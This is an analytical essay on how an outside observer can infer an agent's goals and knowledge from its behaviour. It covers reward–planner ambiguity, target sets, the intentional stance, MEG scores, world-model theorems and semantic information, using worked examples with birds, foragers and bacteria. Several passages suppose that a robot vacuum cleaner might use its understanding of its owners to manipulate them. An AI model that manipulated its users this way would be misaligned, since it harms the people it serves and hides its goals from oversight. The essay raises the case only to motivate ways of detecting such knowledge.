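Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem remains even for an observer who knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything the agent will do. They explain behaviour with a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all the agent's biases and limitations, including false beliefs. The pair (p, R) explains the behaviour π if p(R) = π.

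Every reward function belongs to some pair that explains the behaviour, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. Observation therefore rules out no reward function at all. The natural response is that such a planner is absurd and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. But the simplest explanations include absurd ones:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is always zero.
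- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any explanation has to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three pairs adds only a few lines to that description, so each is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length. For example, the helmsman might want to reach A and be good at it, or want to avoid A and be consistently bad at it.

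Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it would have to contain a great deal of detail about human irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Still, the sign reversal alone prevents us from using simplicity to determine what the helmsman wants.

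Further assumptions can settle what the helmsman's goal is. If we assume that his map is true and that he steers well, his goal is A, whereas if we assume that his goal is B, the map is false. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people make random mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions. This lets them allow for an occasional slip, but they will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need normative, because no amount of observation could establish them. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

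Flint's investigator can't infer both goals and knowledge from behaviour alone. Richens and colleagues describe a similar relation between an agent's behaviour, its goals, and how its world works. Planning derives the behaviour from the other two, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goals from the behaviour and the world. Their own method derives a model of the world from the behaviour and the goals.

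### Goals that the agent does not have now

The example of the helmsman on the other side of the world raised a third difficulty, because none of his present goals required the map. Stating the goal separately works well if the goal is a separate input, as in a navigation program, where we can change the destination and leave everything else alone. But the go-kart that bumps into walls has no setting for its goal. To make it aim for a faster lap, an engineer would have to rewrite part of its program, and an extensive rewrite would include instructions to read the hard drive. Whether the recording is accessible then depends on how much rewriting counts as a change of goal. We also can't allow every hypothetical goal, because the computer's case would then pass the test again.

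### Goals set by an analyst or by a history of selection

In a laboratory, researchers set the goal. Those who studied D.F. chose the goal of posting a card through a slot, then measured how well she did it. If researchers choose the goal before seeing the data, they avoid the problem that some goal can be found to suit any correlation.

But the goal an analyst tests for may not be the agent's. In the experiment with the rotated cursor, researchers who measured only the distance from the target would have missed the goal that the unconscious adaptation served. The risk is greater with an unfamiliar machine. Suppose Flint tests whether his robot vacuum cleaner uses its videos of people to clean better and finds that it doesn't. He still doesn't know whether it uses them to influence those people, which was his main worry.

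Ruth Millikan proposed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that history determines what a biological system is for. A trait's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that explains why the trait survived. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors, so that is the heart's function. An inner signal means whatever had to be true for the parts that respond to it to do their job. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), also counts other histories, such as learning from feedback, and requires the system to produce the outcome in varied conditions.

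These accounts exclude the computer's case, since nothing selected it for its imprints. They also allow for mistakes, because a history can give a system a goal that it is currently failing to reach. However, a history of selection may fit several goals. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly insects. The frogs that caught such things also caught insects and got food. Millikan says that food is what matters, because nutrition explains why the frogs survived. Karen Neander, who also based functions on selection, argued that the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving.

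Suppose an experimenter flicks an inedible pellet past a frog, on the left or the right with equal probability. The frog always registers the correct side and catches the pellet. If we scramble the signal about the side, the frog catches the pellet half the time. The gain from the intact signal is 0.5 if the goal is to catch something small and dark, and 0 if the goal is to get food.

People's goals can also differ from what natural selection favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are certainly not roughly the same as evolution's. Shea's inclusion of learning helps with this, but not with a case that Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure chance, creates an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy would find its way to his house as reliably as he does. But if goals depend on a history of selection or learning, the copy would have no goals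 at first and so would not know the way. Millikan accepts this consequence. It is harder for Flint to accept, because his investigator can use only physical states, which are the same for Davidson and the copy.

### Target sets

Flint himself had proposed a way to identify a system's goal from how it physically behaves. In his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, he describes an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a smaller target set, even when disturbed. The target set can then serve as the goal. If a boat gets back on course for the village after every gust of wind, the village is its target. A living thing's survival may be a target of the same kind.

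A ball in a valley also has a target, since it rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but it has no knowledge. Although its position carries information about the last push, the ball would still roll to the bottom if we moved it somewhere else at random, so no information is accessible for the goal.

The float valve in a water tank is harder to dismiss. The height of the float carries information about the water level, and the valve uses it to keep the tank full. If we fix the float at a random height, the tank often overflows or stays half empty, so the scrambled comparison gives a positive gain. By this standard, the valve knows the water level. McGregor and colleagues describe a long disagreement about whether such simple feedback systems are agents. Anyone who accepts thermostats as agents may accept the valve too.

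A more serious objection is that a target set makes lasting error impossible, because the target is wherever the system tends to end up. The helmsman with the cross on his map always gets back on course for A, so A is his target even if he wants to reach B, and his false map counts as true. The player who always opens the next door also counts as correct.

Target sets are also nested. A boat that returns to the village also returns to the bay and the coast. With a scrambled map, it might still reach the coast but rarely the village, so the map's usefulness depends on which of these sets we call the goal. Choosing the smallest set doesn't settle the question if the boat reaches the village nine times in ten but one particular mooring there only half the time.

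### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating goals as tools for prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a thing when we predict its behaviour "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). We can instead take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from the laws of physics. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. For a program that plays Go well, assuming that it wants to win is much simpler than listing all its internal numbers.

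Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let M_g be the average probability that a range of goal-seeking agents would behave as the system did, and M_d the same for a range of devices that just react to their inputs. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation compared two explanations of the triangle's moves. A device would choose each move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, while an agent would head for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured an agent by over 900 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue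 balloon instead of the 36 it needed, the result still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle started toward one balloon, then seemed to change its mind and went to another. If the observer considered only agents with a fixed goal, describing the triangle as a device predicted its moves about a trillion times better than describing it as an agent. If the observer allowed the goal to change, the agent description was hundreds of trillions of times better. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition relative in the subtitle.

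MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. For a utility function U and a policy π, which gives the probability of each decision in each situation, the score is

MEG_U(π) = highest value of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | S) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum is over the decisions D, S is what each decision depends on, and |D| is the number of options. The maximum is over a set of model policies π′. For each level of success that an agent pursuing U could have, this set contains the most random policy that reaches that level. The set therefore includes incompetent agents as well as perfect ones.

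MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the best model policy has an average log probability of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1, and each equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and that mouse's move. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases if we want to distinguish seeking from avoiding.

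To apply the formula, somebody has to choose which variables are decisions and which are targets. If we call the imprint on the computer's case a decision and its match with the object the target, the case scores 0.37, nearly twice the first mouse's score. MacDermott and colleagues describe the general problem: given enough utility functions, any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore recommend leaving those actions out of the target. That would exclude the imprint, but we could still use the light that the case reflects.

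The goal that best predicts a system's behavior may also be narrower than the one the system is optimal for. MacDermott and colleagues gave an agent in a windy grid a reward for reaching any square in a region. As they enlarged the region, the agent's score for that reward fell, because more policies would reach it by accident. But its score for the best-fitting utility function remained high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. The calculation also uses the real environment, so it would give the helmsman the goal of reaching A, whatever he believes about his map.

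### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues avoid having to find the agent's one true goal. They consider an agent that takes a goal as an input, like the navigation program, and show that if it does well enough at many goals, an investigator can recover a model of its environment from its choices. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time.
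- The agent observes the whole state, and the history and the goal determine what it does.
- For every goal of depth up to n, where n is more than 1, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another state. The investigator can then find an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

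The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a lock gate 30 per cent of the time. The agent may either sound a horn and then try to have the gate open more than k times in 100 pulls, or ring a bell and then try to have it open at most k times. The first goal is more likely to succeed if k is 29 or less, and the second if k is 30 or more. A perfect agent switches from the horn to the bell at 30, so the investigator can work out the probability without seeing the gate. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late. With a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.07 of the true probability.

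The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They contrast their theorem with the older good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. They say the older theorem shows only that the controller's actions are deterministic, a condition the controller could meet by always doing the same thing.

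This approach handles all three difficulties quite well. The computer's case fails because nobody can give it a goal. The investigator knows the agent's goals, so they can infer from its choices how it takes the world to be. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model even if it is false. And if the agent's present goal doesn't depend on the lock gate, the investigator can give it one that does.

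This requires a demanding standard of competence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent that responds only to the current state and the goal is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it falls short of the required success rate. Small weaknesses can add up. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best possible agent to complete a step it must repeat 69 times, its chance of success falls to half the best possible.

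Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends only on the transition in question, such as having the gate open exactly 30 or exactly 31 times in 100 pulls. If the agent passes, with a δ below 0.5, the error is at most

(1 / (2(n + 1))) × 1/(1 − 2δ) + (δ/(1 − 2δ)) × P(1 − P)

For the lock gate, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.03. An agent can pass for the lock gate and fail for everything else, which is closer to how we ordinarily attribute knowledge. But the algorithm needs the true probability as an input to decide whether the agent has passed, so the investigator must already know that probability.

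Richens and colleagues found that the strict requirement may not be necessary in practice. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

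The theorem requires the agent to see the whole state, which is a bigger obstacle to using it as an account of stored information. A player who could see the prize would not need a notebook. The theorem recovers how the world changes in response to actions, which is only part of what an agent might know. Cifuentes extends the result to environments that an agent can only partly observe, and to agents that act partly at random. For random agents, δ has to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals at which the agent has to succeed, though that number still grows exponentially with the goals' depth.

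Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what it knows. They also note that the method could miss knowledge in an agent that has a good model but plans badly. It would certainly miss the knowledge of specialists. A homing pigeon can find its loft from hundreds of kilometres away, but nobody can tell it to fly to the next town instead, so if knowledge required competence at many goals, the pigeon would not count as knowing the way home.

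## Survival as the goal

A homing pigeon can't take on a new goal on request, but like any animal it has to stay alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, base a theory on this goal and apply it to any physical system, including rocks and hurricanes. They object to the usual approach in economics and statistics, where the analyst assigns the system a goal such as earning money or predicting accurately, because information then has meaning for "the external scientist who imputes goals to the system" and not for the system. They also don't rely on a history of selection, because that approach doesn't cover non-living things or newly designed organisms. Their theory depends only on how a system and its surroundings behave from a given moment on, so it suits Flint's investigator and treats Davidson and his swamp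 copy alike.

In their terms, mutual information and similar measures quantify syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of it that a system needs in order to survive.

### Scrambling a memory by degrees

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system, X, and its environment, Y.
2. Choose a starting distribution over their joint states, and a length of time, τ.
3. Choose a viability function, V, which measures how far the system still exists at time τ.
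4. Run the system and environment forward from the actual start, then from starts that keep only some of the information X has about Y.
5. Plot the highest viability reached against the information kept.

The simple scrambled comparison gives only the two ends of this plot. To get the points in between, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a coarse-graining φ, a function that merges some states of the environment into groups. The system's starting state then depends only on the group:

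p̂(x|y) = p(x|φ(y))

If φ keeps every state separate, nothing changes. If it merges them all, the system and its environment start out independent.

Suppose a bird has hidden its food in one of four equally likely places, and its memory holds 2 bits that identify the place. The memory also holds 1 irrelevant bit, such as which of two trees fell in a storm. For simplicity, let viability be the probability of surviving the winter. The bird has time to search only one place, and survives with probability 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.1 if it doesn't. With its memory intact, its viability is 0.9. With a fully scrambled memory, it finds the food a quarter of the time, so its viability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If φ merges places 1 and 2, the memory indicates one of them at random whenever the food is in either.

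| Distinctions left in the memory | Bits kept | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| All four places, and the fallen tree | 3 | 0.9 |
| All four places | 2 | 0.9 |
| Place 1, place 2, or one of the others | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Places 1 and 2, or places 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the fallen tree | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 0 | 0.3 |

The plot uses the best result for each number of bits, so its height at 1 bit is 0.5. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define four measures, which come out as follows for the bird:

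- The value of information is the actual viability minus the viability after full scrambling: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.
- The amount of semantic information is the fewest bits that leave viability at its actual level, which is 2 bits.
- Semantic efficiency is the amount of semantic information divided by all the syntactic information, here 2/3.
- The semantic content of a memory state is the set of probabilities it gives to states of the environment once only those fewest bits remain. If the memory names place 3 and the left-hand tree, its content is that the food is certainly in place 3 and that either tree may have fallen.

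The value can change while the amount stays the same. If the forest had so much other food that a bird searching the wrong place survived with probability 0.85, the value would fall to about 0.04, but the amount would still be 2 bits. The content may also not be unique. A bird that remembers two hoards but needs only one could lose either memory without harm, so there are two equally good answers to what its memory means.

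### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare rocks, hurricanes, and birds that have hidden food. If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, they are no more likely to have crumbled to dust than if we had left them in place, so whatever information they carry about their own fields has almost no value. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but if we swap hurricanes between different stretches of warm ocean and wait an hour, they last about as well as before, so their information also has little value. If we put the birds into random forests for a year, many will starve because their memories no longer match their surroundings, so their information has a high value.

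The theory is also right about the metal case around Flint's computer. Swapping cases between rooms would not make them rust any faster, so the imprints on them have no value, even though we could invent a goal they serve.

However, the conclusion about hurricanes depends on the starting distribution, which in the example includes only warm oceans. If it also included cold ones, swapping would put many hurricanes over cold water, where they would die out within days. A hurricane's position would then carry information it needed to survive, even though no part of it senses or remembers anything.

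The bird's memory is an example of stored semantic information, which we measure by scrambling the starting state and leaving everything afterwards alone. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may start with no information about where the sugar is and pick it up on the way. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observed semantic information. They leave the start alone and scramble the transfer entropy, which at each step is

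I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

This is how much the environment's present state reveals about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state reveals.

### Low entropy as a stand-in for existence

The viability function that Kolchinsky and Wolpert use is not the chance of survival but negative entropy, V = −H(X_τ), where X_τ is the system's state at time τ. One reason is that an organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of its possible states. They cite an estimate that for every living arrangement of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium, there are about 2^46,000,000 arrangements in all. If its state is very uncertain, it is therefore probably dead. With N possible states, of which A are viable, the probability of being in a viable one is at most about

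(log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ A)

If N is 2^100, A is 2^10 and the entropy is 91 bits, this is 9/90, or 0.1.

The other reason is that physics relates entropy to heat and work, which lets us compare the energy needed to acquire information with the energy gained by using it. In one example, a hamburger with a million joules of energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. At room temperature, acquiring the bit that identifies the right place takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. Without that bit, the system misses half a million joules on average.

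They also describe a small model where food is in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is and can eat it from one place away. Its memory holds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Only about 1.37 of those bits are semantic, because the three middle places are all within reach and the agent doesn't need to know which one has the food. The efficiency is about 0.6 and the value is about 22.1 bits. Dividing the value by the 2.32 bits gives about 9.5, which they call the thermodynamic multiplier, the benefit of the information relative to the minimum energy it requires.

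The value of 22.1 is less informative than it looks because it depends on how much entropy the model assigns to being dead. The model assigns 100 bits, and an agent with a scrambled memory starves roughly a quarter of the time, so the value is roughly a quarter of 100. If the model assigned 200 bits instead, the value would roughly double, although the agent would know no more and starve no more often.

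Low entropy is also an odd measure of being alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a system can have low entropy and still be outside its viable states, and that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability by this measure. The measure would also rate a bird that froze solid as highly viable. They consider using the probability of being in a viable state instead, as in the example of the bird, but nobody can list the viable states of even a bacterium. Distance from thermal equilibrium is another candidate, but a system in contact with both a hot and a cold body generally has no equilibrium to measure from.

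Later work has mostly chosen a measure of survival to suit the case. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) calls the probability of being in a viable set a natural choice. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests the work a system has to spend or, for organisms, the change in a resource such as carbon or phosphorus.

This freedom weakens the original complaint about goals imposed from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, but reply that it has to make sense for any physical system, that continuing to exist is necessary for almost any other goal, and that it may be possible to derive the function from how the system and environment behave. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, goes further and says that viability emerges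 from the agent's own dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. That seems premature while designers still pick the viability function for each new model. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that survival leaves the analyst far less freedom than a choice among all possible goals.

### Simulated foragers and bacteria

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, were the first to apply the theory to a fairly realistic model of an organism. Their forager moves over a square at constant speed, burning fuel. It senses food up to 4 units away, turns towards it, and collects anything within 1 unit. They defined viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They added random errors to the direction it turned, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error.

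Small errors hardly mattered. Food at the edge of the sensor's range still comes within reach if the forager is off course by no more than the angle whose sine is 1/4, which is about 14.5 degrees either way. The forager therefore only needs to aim within a band of 29 degrees, about a twelfth of a circle, and this takes

log₂(360/29) ≈ 3.6 bits

Expected lifetime was almost constant above this threshold but fell sharply below it, where the forager sometimes missed its food. An extra bit was worth most near the threshold. The threshold stayed the same at six speeds and under four ways of searching, because it depends only on the ratio of the two distances.

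The word "almost" is necessary because a forager that is slightly off course has to travel slightly further, so any error does some harm. No finite number of bits preserves viability exactly. The efficiency is uninformative too, because a perfect sensor specifies a direction with infinite precision and so provides infinitely many bits. The figure of 3.6 bits is meaningful only if we ignore small losses of viability.

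Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, included such an allowance in the definition. They simulated a bacterium on a grid of 100 squares, where a moving source released nutrients. The bacterium starves after 20 steps without food. At each step it counts the nutrients around it, up to nine. If the count has fallen or is zero, it moves at random; otherwise it keeps going in the same direction. The researchers limited how high it could count, ran 20,000 simulations for each limit, and accepted any limit that kept the survival rate after 200 steps within 10 per cent of the normal rate.

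When nutrients were scarce, the bacterium only needed to count up to three. When the source released two or three times as many, the bacterium had to count up to four, because its count would reach a lower limit too easily for it to detect the number rising. Survival rose roughly in line with transfer entropy in the scarce environment but levelled off in the richer ones.

The theory requires trying every possible way of scrambling, which neither study did. Even ten environmental states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Both studies varied only one feature of the sensor, so another way of scrambling might preserve viability with fewer bits. Their results are best read as upper limits on the number of bits needed.

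*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) studies a simulated planet where black and white daisies regulate the temperature by absorbing or reflecting light. It measures viability as the share of habitable land the daisies cover. The paper leaves out the scrambling because it is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so its results show how strongly the daisies and the planet are correlated, but not which correlations keep the daisies alive. Bartlett and colleagues report thresholds like the forager's in other simulations, and propose experiments with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules.

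### Choosing the boundary and the timescale

The daisy model has four variables: the areas covered by the two kinds of daisy, the planet's temperature and the brightness of its star. There are 14 ways to divide them between a system and its environment. Sowinski and colleagues treated the daisies as the system, which is a natural choice, but the equations don't require it.

The choice of system can change whether information has positive or negative value. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. If the system is the bee, information about where the bear is has negative value, because a bee with a scrambled sense of direction would miss and live. If the system is the hive, the same information has positive value. The value also depends on the timescale. The bird's memory has no value over the next minute, because the bird won't starve that soon even without it, or over the next century,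 because the bird will be dead by then either way.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that maximise the value of information or one of the other measures. They suggest that this could also identify agents automatically, as the parts of the world with the most semantic information. Maximising works well for the timescale, since the bird's memory would be most valuable over roughly a winter. But they leave open which measure to maximise, and different measures may give different boundaries.

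Maximising over starting distributions is harder to defend, because the result measures how well the bird could use information rather than how much it has. A starting distribution includes the correlation between the bird's memory and the forest, so the best one gives the bird an accurate memory even if the actual bird has never hidden any food.

Taking the maximum also leaves no way to represent error. The maximum can never be negative, because if a system and its environment are independent to begin with, scrambling changes nothing and the value is zero. Yet Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative values to represent a system that is mistaken about the world, and they count this as a strength of their theory.

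### Harmful and useless knowledge

Their example of negative value is a version of the agent in the row of five places that moves away from where it believes the food is. Its memory is perfectly accurate, but it would starve less often with a scrambled one, so the value of its information is about −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, the same as for the agent that looks for food, because the definition counts bits that change viability in either direction. We therefore need the value as well as the amount to show that information is accessible, in the sense of serving a goal. Brand and colleagues avoid this problem, perhaps unintentionally, because they accept any scrambling that leaves viability high enough. For the food-avoiding agent, the amount by their definition would be zero.

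The helpful and harmful effects of stored information can also cancel out. Suppose a bird remembers correctly where its food is, which raises its chance of survival by 0.2, but misremembers where a hawk nests, which lowers that chance by 0.2. Scrambling the whole memory doesn't change the bird's chance of survival, so it has 0 bits of semantic information under the original definition, even though scrambling either part alone would change that chance. An exact balance must be rare, but a rough balance is enough when there is an allowance of 10 per cent.

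The most serious difficulty is that much of what people know doesn't help them survive. Jack would live just as long if he forgot where Beatrice Ogden lives. Flint's robot vacuum cleaner would probably last as long with or without a detailed understanding of its owners' psychology. Under the theory, that understanding would therefore contain little or no semantic information, even though it is the case that worried Flint.

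One reply is to look at a larger system. *Cognition spaces* (2026) treats the artificial part of a human–AI pair as the human's instrument rather than a viable agent in its own right, and considers the viability of the pair. But an owner may survive while the vacuum cleaner manipulates them. Another reply is to add goals. Bartlett and colleagues list growth and replication alongside survival as organisms' own goals, and treat information that helps a population grow, as in Kelly gambling, as a special kind of semantic information. This would more naturally cover the bee that dies for its hive, but somebody would then have to decide which goal to use when goals conflict.

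The homing pigeon is a problem even for the longer list. If it landed in a town full of scraps and other pigeons, it might live as long and raise as many young there as at its loft. Scrambling its sense of direction would then not shorten its life or reduce the number of young it raised. Under the theory, it would therefore have no semantic information about the way home, no matter how reliably it flew there.
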